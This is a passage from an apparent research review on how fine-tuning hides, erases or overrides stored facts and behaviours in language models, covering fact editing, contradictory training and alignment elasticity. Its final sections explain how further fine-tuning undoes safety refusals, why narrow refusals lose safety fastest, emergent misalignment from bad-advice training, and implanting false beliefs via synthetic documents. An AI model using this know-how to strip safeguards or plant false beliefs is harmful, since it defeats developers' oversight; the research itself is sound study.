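The old states all move together, so the differences between them, which distinguish one person's employer from another's, barely change. This shift is also much faster than learning individual facts. In the simplified model, the shared part of the errors affects every state with a weight of α = 0.5, while each new fact's own error affects its own state with a weight of 1/128, because there are 128 new facts.

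**Why recall recovers**

Normalisation layers in transformers rescale the internal state to a fixed size, so if the common shift grows, the part of the state that identifies an individual fact must shrink. For example, if that part has length 1 and the shift adds 1.1 at a right angle to it, normalisation shrinks it to 1/√(1 + 1.1²), or 67% of its former size.

Early in fine-tuning, this shrinkage helps the model fit the new data, because the individual parts of the new facts still favour wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts favour the right answers, and shrinking them raises the loss. Gradient descent then reduces the shift, for the old facts as well as the new. In the simplified model, the shift grows when the following quantity is positive and retreats when it is negative:

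(size of individual part × benefit from shared direction) − (size of shift × benefit from individual part)

Each benefit measures how much that part favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalisation layer from the simplified model, it lost the old facts and never recovered them.

Recall erodes because keys also overlap slightly in ways that differ from fact to fact, as in the example with 650 updates. The resulting changes accumulate, and nothing in the mechanism reverses them. When the simplified model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a randomly chosen new fact.

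### Restoring the hidden facts

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the common shift. In the transformer, they subtracted the average change in the scores of the old facts from each fact's own scores. The collapse disappeared and recall stayed nearly perfect at first, leaving only the slow erosion. When they kept only the average change, recall still collapsed and recovered, though the collapse was shallower.

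They also blocked the common shift throughout training in the simplified model. This prevented the early collapse but did not reduce the erosion. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of group A's facts, compared with 51% without the intervention.

One experiment fine-tuned the pretrained language model OLMo 2 1B on two kinds of new facts and tracked 422 facts from a public collection. One kind gave randomly assigned details about invented people. The other covered real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to a tracked fact.

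The questions about the tracked facts varied too much for the researchers to average the shift over those facts as before. Instead, they removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, which accounted for about 15% of that change by squared magnitude. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the tracked facts.

| New facts | Step | Tracked facts recalled | After removing the component |
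|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model forget some of what it had just learned. At step 400, recall fell from 90% to 40% for the facts about invented people and from 100% to 66% for the product facts. But the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. At the point in training when the unedited model had also learned 66% of the product facts, it recalled 72% of the tracked facts, compared with 79% for the edited model.

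With real products, recall of the tracked facts never recovered on its own. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared direction therefore kept helping the model predict the new answers, so training did not remove it. Most real fine-tuning data contains such patterns, so developers shouldn't expect old facts to reappear if they train for longer.

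The evidence has clear limits. Palit and colleagues made the simplified model deliberately extreme, and they expect recovery to be weaker on real data. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways too. All their tests used short factual answers, so they don't show whether a common shift can hide a memorised page of text.

### Why memorised passages are hard to dislodge

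Each token in a memorised passage can depend on different earlier words, so the passage doesn't have a single key and answer. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". The model's prediction of "thank" depends on the name Dursley near the start of the sentence, but its prediction of "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". The model still produces the same ending when the family's name is changed to Weasley, so the trigger is partly the passage's meaning and not just its exact words.

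Huang and colleagues used their matched pair of models, only the first of which was trained on the inserted passages, to measure how much a memorised passage relies on general language ability. The second model still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the first model into the second. The second model could then produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful cases still worked when the layer's own calculation used the second model's weights.

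These findings help to explain why memorised passages survive. New text uses the same grammar and common phrases, which the model already predicts well, so training on it should change those predictions little. If training did make them worse, the loss on the new text would rise and later steps would correct them. This protection should be weaker if the new data is very different from ordinary text.

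However, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon et al., 2024) found that changing a small fraction of a model's weights could stop it from reciting a passage. The researchers studied 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M reproduced exactly. Many layers and components contributed to the recitation, but the gradients for memorised passages were relatively larger in the lower layers. One component in a low layer responded especially strongly to rare words in the prompt. The researchers then trained the model to make the passages less likely while keeping its output on other text the same. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as updating all of them, while updating a random 0.1% did not work.

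Huang and colleagues showed that this method had not erased the passages. They used slightly altered prompts to test it and a related method that updates all the weights. Some prompts started at another point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. They recovered 56% of the passages in full, up from 22% with the original prompts. A small, targeted update can stop some prompts from retrieving a passage while others still retrieve it. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target the passage, so it is even less likely to remove it.

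### Fine-tuning takes fewer and smaller steps

Fine-tuning also changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Palit and colleagues pretrained their small transformer for 16,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0005, then fine-tuned it for 1,200 steps at a peak of 0.0000375. Multiplying steps by peak learning rate gives a total about 180 times smaller for fine-tuning. This was still enough to stop the model from producing most of group A's facts, so keeping fine-tuning short protects stored content from erasure much better than it protects the model's ability to produce that content.

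Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, explain why these two kinds of loss depend differently on the number and size of the steps. They pretrained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol had several interchangeable written forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped writing the other forms. But for far longer, often by orders of magnitude, they still represented those forms internally as equivalent to the ones they used, and could interpret them in a prompt.

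Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a widely used algorithm that makes each step roughly as large as the learning rate, even when the gradient is small. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about η × t after t steps. If the direction is random, the steps partly cancel and the weight moves only about η × √t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore

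- proportional to 1/η for a consistent push, and
- proportional to 1/η² for random movement.

Across three learning rates, the time the models took to stop writing the dropped synonyms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time they took to lose their internal representations of those words was inversely proportional to its square. If the first change took 100 steps and the second took 10,000, halving the learning rate would lengthen them to 200 and 40,000 steps. A developer who lowers the learning rate therefore has to train longer to change the model's behaviour, but the time before the underlying knowledge fades grows by a larger factor.

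To check that random movement caused the slow loss, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it ignored words the model already considered very unlikely. This stopped the model from suppressing the dropped synonyms any further, but its representations of them deteriorated at the same rate.

With real language, a model may start to lose stored content much sooner after it stops producing it. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French well before step 100, and its internal representations of French began to deteriorate soon after that step. Before that deterioration, the model recovered its French immediately when retrained on it, but afterwards it relearned French much less well. A fine-tuning round with 5,000 examples, three passes and a batch size of 16 takes about 940 steps. The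 timing of the deterioration depends on the model and learning rate, so such a round wouldn't necessarily erase a language from a large model. But some fine-tuning runs may last long enough for stored content to start deteriorating.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that smaller updates reduce forgetting, up to a point. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower fine-tuning learning rates caused less forgetting of English but required more steps. Below a certain rate, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps without making the final model any better.

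### Where the explanations disagree

These explanations predict losses in different circumstances.

| Explanation | Old content is most at risk when | It should mostly survive when |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping keys | New facts resemble old ones | New facts are unrelated or already known |
| Common shift | New answers come from one group | New answers are varied |
| Shared language ability | Training damages general prediction | New text uses the same ability |
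| Random movement | Training is long or its steps are large | Training is short and its steps are small |
| Limited capacity | A small model has trained on a huge amount of text | The model has room to spare |

Palit and colleagues found that old facts move together during the collapse, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the internal representations of old facts also rearranged relative to one another, which a common shift alone would not cause. The timing and data may explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues followed training for 100 passes over facts with many different answers, which is closer to the slow erosion that Palit and colleagues saw with C. Repeating the Kaplan experiment with all the new places in a few countries, and measuring the first few dozen steps, would show whether a common shift appears there too.

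Researchers also disagree on what causes the slow loss of stored content. In the simplified model of Palit and colleagues, errors on new facts cause the loss, so it should slow as the language model learns those facts. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random movement, which continues after the model's behaviour has settled. Kaplan and colleagues found that old representations stopped drifting early when the model learned random identifiers, which fits the first explanation better. But a model can learn a fixed list of facts perfectly, which leaves few errors to cause further movement. The artificial language used by Luo and colleagues, like ordinary text, always included choices that the model couldn't predict. Random movement is therefore likely to matter more when developers train on a steady supply of new documents than when they repeat a short list of facts.

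The role of capacity is less clear. Marek and colleagues found that a 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish well without losing English, while one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could, when they also penalised changes to its English predictions. Kaplan and colleagues argue against capacity as the cause in their experiment, because a million random identifiers caused so little forgetting. But their test required little capacity. Choosing among about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits per fact, so a million facts need less than 8 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 5.4 billion bits. The experiment shows that similarity can cause forgetting when the new facts need little space, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is nearly full.

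## What happens when new data contradicts a memorised fact?

Fine-tuning a model on a statement that contradicts a stored fact usually changes its answer to the question used in training, but the old answer often remains almost as likely. It can return when someone rewords or reverses the question, or when the model has to draw a conclusion from the fact. Contradictory training can also make a model get many unrelated facts wrong.

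### Overriding a fact in the prompt

The simplest way to contradict a memorised fact is to put the new claim in the prompt, which involves no training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this by pairing countries with the wrong capitals in about 63,000 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. They counted how often Pythia and GPT-2 models answered with the city in the prompt and how often with the memorised capital.

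The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the models gave its real capital instead of the city named in the prompt. They were also less likely to adopt the prompt's city if it was common, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the memorised capital more often. But that answer was not hard to suppress. When Yu and colleagues rescaled the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the prompt's city 88% of the time and the memorised capital 4%.

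This is only indirect evidence about training, because the weights that store the fact stay the same, and the model answers "Warsaw" again when the sentence about London is removed. Training keeps changing the scores of both answers until the loss is low, so a model that sticks to a memorised fact despite one contradictory sentence in the prompt may still change its answer after a few gradient steps.

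The result also depends heavily on the prompt. According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), models almost always adopt a false answer when a coherent, persuasive paragraph supports it. Reasoning from a false premise is harder for models than repeating it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), when the premises contradicted what the model had stored, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. Fine-tuning helped only slightly.

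Well-known facts may even be more fragile in training than obscure ones. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four recent open models on false facts, such as that France's capital is Lyon. The models were then more likely to get other facts wrong if those facts had popular answers, meaning answers that many facts share. Yu and colleagues measured popularity by counting mentions of countries and cities, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that we can't predict how well a fact will survive training from how well it withstands a prompt that contradicts it.

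### How many contrary examples it takes

A model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Suppose Pellam Shipping and Orsett Bank are the only candidates for Tomas Reuter's employer. Pellam's probability then depends only on its lead, the gap between the two scores:

p(Pellam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

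A lead of 4 gives Pellam a probability of 98%. In the simple lookup model from the previous section, each training example that names Orsett lowers the lead in proportion to the model's error, which here is just the probability it still gives Pellam:

fall in lead = s × p(Pellam)

The learning rate determines s. If s is 1, successive examples reduce a lead of 4 to 3.02, 2.06, 1.18, 0.41 and then −0.19, so the fifth example changes the answer. A lead of 8 makes Pellam about 3,000 times as probable as Orsett, compared with 55 times for a lead of 4, but overturning it takes only nine examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the lead, not the odds.

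After those five examples, Pellam still has a probability of 45%. Each further example changes the model less because the error keeps shrinking, so bringing Orsett to 98% takes about 55 more. If a developer stops as soon as the greedy answer changes, the old answer is still nearly as likely as the new one, and a small update in a later round of fine-tuning could bring it back.

**Other wordings** of the question are affected less. If the key for a reworded question has an overlap of 0.5 with the key for the trained one, the lead on the reworded question falls half as much. When the lead on the trained question has gone from 4 to −4, the lead on the reworded one has only gone from 4 to 0, so Pellam and Orsett are tied.

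**Answers to reversed questions** may not change at all. The model may still answer "Who works for Pellam Shipping?" with Reuter's name, because no example about Orsett trains it to stop. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Berglund and colleagues (2024) on this "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

**Inferences** have the same problem. The model may have stored separately that Reuter works at the docks or travels to Pellam's head office, and a sentence about Orsett doesn't correct either of these.

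Training on varied examples helps a model apply a new fact. O'Neill and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model invented facts, most of which conflicted with its general knowledge, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. They asked it to state each fact and to apply it, for example by judging whether a vessel made of the metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded the answers twice, once requiring the right conclusion and once accepting any answer that showed knowledge of the fact. After training on a repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, because the model could often state a fact it could not apply. After training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

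Varied examples also protected facts taught earlier. After learning twenty facts one after another, the model answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if all the training used varied examples, and 1% if it all used repeated statements. In a separate experiment, using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, whereas changing how the model learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements changed the weights more, so part of the benefit of varied examples may come from their smaller updates.

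Training a model on false facts can even lead it to give correct answers. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on false triples such as "Germany–capital–Paris". When asked about facts it had failed to give before training, the model now gave the false answer 56% of the time, the correct answer 7% of the time, and neither 37% of the time. The training may have taught the model how to answer that type of question, which let it retrieve facts it had already stored.

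### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied facts that were new to a model but not chosen to contradict what it had learned. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of example questions and also sampled many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

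The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. This fits the softmax account, because the right answer starts far behind whatever the model would have guessed. After 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and leaving out the unknown facts made almost no difference. The harm came as it learned them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a regression:

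accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training set known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown. A model that has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, it should score about 36.4%.

Losses were larger than the average on facts the model knew well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. After 50 passes on facts the model had been only partly sure of, accuracy on the same questions was 97.5%, so the number of passes alone was not enough to cause the drop.

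More recent studies found the same main pattern. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged its knowledge of old ones, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing in old facts helped only partly. Kaplan and colleagues, who found the 15-point loss described in the previous section, also tested ordinary instruction data, in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts rose early in training, then fell 7.4 points from its peak, ending only about 2.6 points below its level before fine-tuning.

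### Are contradictions worse than new facts?

In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) compared learning new facts with learning contradictory ones. They trained GPT-2 models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones about invented people and things. The smallest model still recalled about 93% of the original 2,000. They then trained it on 1,000 statements contradicting the second set, and its recall of the original, unrelated facts collapsed. That recall fell below 60% even when they contradicted only 10 to 100 facts. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

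Longer training could explain some of the damage, because full fine-tuning took twice as many passes to learn contradictions as to learn new facts. It can't explain all of it, since contradictions were also more destructive when the researchers trained a small set of added weights with the same settings in both conditions. A more likely cause is the size of the errors. To learn a contradiction, the model has to undo the old answer's lead as well as build one for the new answer, so it makes large errors for longer, and correcting each error also changes the scores of other facts. Clemente and colleagues used short facts in similar wording, which makes such interference more likely.

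The line between new and contradictory facts is also not always clear. Many facts that Gekhman and colleagues classed as unknown were about real places and people, and the model already had wrong guesses about them. For example, when asked where Benedict is, it answered "Louisiana" or "New Mexico", while the dataset's answer was Hubbard County. Training had to overturn those guesses, which may be why unknown facts did more harm in that study than invented ones did to GPT-2.

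Zhang and colleagues found severe damage when they trained four newer models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false facts. They built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikidata, a public database, linking facts that shared a person, place or thing. For each false fact, they trained on 150 questions and answers about it, plus 500 on other subjects to limit side effects. They then retested the model on questions it had answered correctly before about facts up to five links away. About 36% of the answers were now wrong. Similar names explained little of this, because pairs with very similar names made up less than 1% of the total.

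In another test, they trained two of the models on 100 false facts at once, then asked about people and things those facts didn't mention. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lost about 90% of its correct answers on both sets of updates. Gemma 4 31B lost 77% on one set but only 9% on the other, so the damage depends heavily on the model and data.

A loss of 90% after only 100 updates looks more like the common shift described in the previous section than the separate erasure of thousands of facts. If so, many of the lost answers may only be hidden. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a matching test with new facts that contradicted nothing, so their figures don't show how much of the damage the contradictions caused.

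### Spillover into unrelated answers

A model can also use a new fact where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each ending in one of twelve keywords. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions about other subjects, such as jobs or countries.

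How surprising the keyword was before training best predicted priming. Training caused priming when the model had initially given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and little priming otherwise. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after only three exposures to the text, spaced 20 batches apart. To test whether surprise caused the priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword easier to predict. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

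A contradiction is surprising almost by definition, so training on one should affect the model's answers to other questions, an effect called priming, more than training on a statement that fits what the model already stores. One explanation is that training has to raise a surprising word's score further, and some of that increase reaches similar questions. As this would predict, priming rose along with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but it did not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism. When they put the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them, surprise had a much weaker link with priming.

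### Why late checkpoints take in new facts less well

The state of the model before an update also matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how widely models spread their use of the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of "memory vectors", which are rows of its weights. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each vector's coefficient over many tokens, scaled the averages so that they added up to 1, and calculated

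knowledge entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of vector i, and then added up the results for all layers. With four equally used vectors, the entropy of a layer is log 4, or 1.39. If one vector has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, it is only 0.17.

Knowledge entropy, which is lower when a model relies on fewer vectors, fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on medical abstracts, with paragraphs about invented subjects inserted ten times. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented subjects and lost more performance on six general tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that when a model relies on fewer vectors, new training keeps changing those same vectors and overwrites what they hold.

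Entropy and learning were closely correlated (0.94), but almost anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both. Kim and colleagues got better evidence by scaling up the weights that activate the less-used half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. The model then learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than a mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar entropy, so entropy is at most part of the cause. The learning rate is also very low by the end of pretraining, and returning to a much higher one may disrupt a late checkpoint more than an earlier one.

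Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since later Pythia checkpoints memorised longer stretches of inserted passages than earlier ones did. But they measured word-for-word recall, while Kim and colleagues tested knowledge of facts, so a model could get better at reproducing text even as it gets worse at learning what the text says.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid these side effects by changing only the weights that produce one fact. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to the feed-forward weights of one layer or a few neighbouring layers, so that a prompt such as "Marie Curie discovered" produces "krypton" instead of "radium". MEMIT can make thousands of these edits at once.

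These edits seem to suppress the old fact without removing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many different edits depend on. They used 3,000 edited facts to choose between 4.5% and 15% of the weights in an edited layer, depending on the model and method, and set them to zero. With the same weights set to zero, the original answer also became more probable than the edited one again for 68% to 82% of the edited facts they had not used to choose the weights. When they blocked the selected weights during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

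Holmov and colleagues trace the effect to attention. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so much that it drowns out the original fact. They argue that this is why edits fail to carry over to related facts. The finding may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer, whereas ROME changes only one and leaves the old answer in the others.

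*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how well edited facts carry over to tasks that depend on them indirectly. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, then set it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, did poorly throughout, though it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits.

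Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, worked much better. The model used most of the false facts in these tasks and defended them when challenged. But it did not consistently treat facts that contradicted basic knowledge as true. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The old and new facts were both in the weights, and which one the model used depended on the type of question.

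Side effects also build up over many edits. Clemente and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT get worse with successive edits, although published evaluations typically test one edit at a time. Even a single edit can seriously harm a model. Holmov and colleagues found that a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL raised average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and in extreme cases to above a million. MEMIT barely changed perplexity in the same model, even with 1,000 edits made together.

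### Outdated answers after training on newer text

Most of these experiments swap one name for another, which is harder for a model to learn than a real change. No other text supports the claim that Lyon is France's capital, but when Reuter changes jobs, other pages may mention the new office and colleagues. Results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that models learn such plausible, well-supported changes more easily.

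Training on newer text doesn't reliably bring a model up to date. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites two earlier findings. Luu and colleagues (2022) found that further pretraining on text from a later period gave only a fraction of the improvement that fine-tuning on task data from that period did. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that the effective knowledge cutoff of released models, the date up to which their knowledge is current, is often earlier than the date their developers state.

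One likely reason a model keeps giving the old answer is that new collections of text repeat a lot of old text. Suppose 30 pages in the new data name Orsett as Reuter's employer and 20 still name Pellam. If nothing in the pages helps the model tell which are current, it minimises its loss by giving Orsett a probability of 60% and Pellam 40%. More training on the same pages won't remove the old answer, because some of them still support it. A developer would have to find and correct the outdated pages, or add dates so that the model can learn when each answer applied.

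Adding dates to the facts may be the better solution when the old fact was once true. Clemente and colleagues give the example of Pluto, where people who learned that it was no longer classed as a planet still remember that it used to be. A model that learns "Reuter worked for Pellam until March and has worked for Orsett since" doesn't need to lose the first fact to answer correctly about the second. But it has to interpret an undated question as being about the present, so a test for outdated answers should include questions that mention no date.

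## Why can behaviour learned early outlast later training?

Behaviour can return after training has suppressed it, much as memorised facts can. If a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests, a little further training often makes it comply again. One explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning, but the order and variety of the data also affect what lasts, even when researchers hold the amount fixed. Some behaviour also lasts because later training never covers the situations that trigger it.

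### The elasticity account

Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this training works against a property of language models that they call elasticity. It has two parts:

- **Resistance** is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour during alignment training.
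- **Rebound** is the tendency of an aligned model to return to that behaviour when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction. The more alignment training the model has had, the faster it returns.

Their theory treats a model as a compression program, with its loss as the length of the code, so training on several datasets amounts to finding one code that suits them all. A model with limited weights can't suit them all perfectly. Suppose it trains on a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a tiny third dataset that stands for later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model fits the other two less well. Ji and colleagues derive how the two declines compare, up to a constant factor:

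decline in fit to alignment data = k × decline in fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 million of alignment data, k is 100,000. Fine-tuning that raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.00001, too little to notice, would raise the loss on alignment data by about 1. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

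However, the theorem describes a model that trains on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Suppose a million pretraining examples comply with a certain kind of request and a thousand alignment examples refuse it. A model that fitted the combined data would refuse about 0.1% of the time, but a model that trains on the refusals last may refuse nearly every time. During later fine-tuning, each gradient step depends only on the current weights and the current batch, so the size of the pretraining dataset can affect the result only through the weights that pretraining produced. The theorem therefore doesn't show that later fine-tuning on unrelated data moves a model towards the point where it would settle if it trained on everything at once.

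Joint training also has no order, and the theorem's argument is only about the quantity of data, so it can't explain why early data would have an advantage over late data of the same size. The theorem assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, with a few patterns making up most of the data. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

### Testing resistance and rebound

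To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected answers from every checkpoint, then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower for the later checkpoints, by between 0.1% and 30%, with a median of about 8%.

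This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because all the checkpoints were taken during or at the end of fine-tuning. The later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier one's state, which alone may make the earlier answers easy to relearn. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If earlier checkpoints gave less varied answers, any model would fit them more easily. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would test this explanation.

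In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to users' questions. Models that had trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour by that point.

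Error size can explain the fast early drop without any pull from pretraining. A model that gives negative text a very low probability makes a large error on each negative example, so each example changes the model more. But error size alone can't explain why the models with more positive training ended lower. If they had moved back along the same path as the others, they would have passed through the same scores a little later.

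Scores for larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, when they compared versions pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. That comparison is their only direct test of the amount of pretraining data, and it covers a narrow range. Later checkpoints may also differ in other ways, such as a reduced ability to learn from new data (loss of plasticity).

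### Why narrow habits are fragile

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound through individual gradient steps. They define an alignment score, S, as the probability that the model gives an aligned reply, and calculate how one step of fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, a reply is a single token and training on one reply doesn't directly change the score of any other:

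change in S = η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force comes from the training data. It is positive if the data resembles the model's own aligned replies more than its unaligned ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The rebound force depends only on what the model currently says:

rebound force = −S × A + (1 − S) × B

A measures how narrow the model's aligned replies are, and B does the same for its unaligned replies. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned replies, where each probability is conditional on the reply being aligned. It is 1 for a model that always refuses in the same words and 0.1 for a model that chooses evenly among ten refusals.

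Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 90% of the time and its unaligned replies are varied, with a B of 0.01. A developer then fine-tunes it on data that resembles neither the refusals nor the unaligned replies, so the driving force is zero.

- With one stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90.
- With ten equally likely refusals, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.09.

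The model with one stock refusal therefore starts to lose its safety ten times as fast. While the developer was training it on that refusal, the driving force of 1 was just enough to outweigh the rebound force, but only the rebound force remains once the data changes.

In these formulas, training on a new reply takes probability away from the replies the model already gives, and it takes the most from very likely replies. The formulas don't refer to pretraining, so a narrow habit is fragile whichever stage of training taught it. They also treat good and bad behaviour alike, so a model with a narrow habit of misbehaving should lose that habit easily too.

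Huang and colleagues tested both predictions on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To vary narrowness, they paired the same harmful requests with four sets of refusals: one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, refusals written by another model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared from the same starting safety score. This happened whether the later fine-tuning used harmful data or ordinary instructions. The more varied refusals were probably also longer and more specific, so variety may not be the only cause.

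To test the symmetry, the researchers trained models on bad advice until the models misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Retraining on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour within a few steps. The elasticity account would also predict this, because the base model mostly behaved well on those questions.

The experiments support the predicted direction of the effects, but Huang and colleagues could not calculate the forces themselves for models of this size. In a real model, training on one reply also changes the probability of similar replies. Their full formula includes this effect, but relies on the assumption that the pattern of similarities stays fairly stable during fine-tuning.

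### Reversed behaviour leaves a trace

Huang and colleagues found that a learned behaviour still affects a model after further fine-tuning has reversed it, so the model has not simply returned to its pretrained state. They trained models on a behaviour for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on the opposite behaviour until the score was back at its starting level. For safety and sentiment, they required a match to within half a percentage point. When they trained on the first behaviour again, models that had originally trained on it for longer relearned it faster. They call this rehearsal priming, and found it for safe answers, bad advice, positive reviews and negative reviews.

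They also measured how probable each model found the original training data once its behaviour was back to the starting level. For safe answers in Gemma 2 2B, one set of runs gave these results:

| Original training on safe answers | Average log-probability per token after reversal | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.376 | 25% |
| 128 steps | −1.152 | 32% |
| 1,024 steps | −1.041 | 35% |

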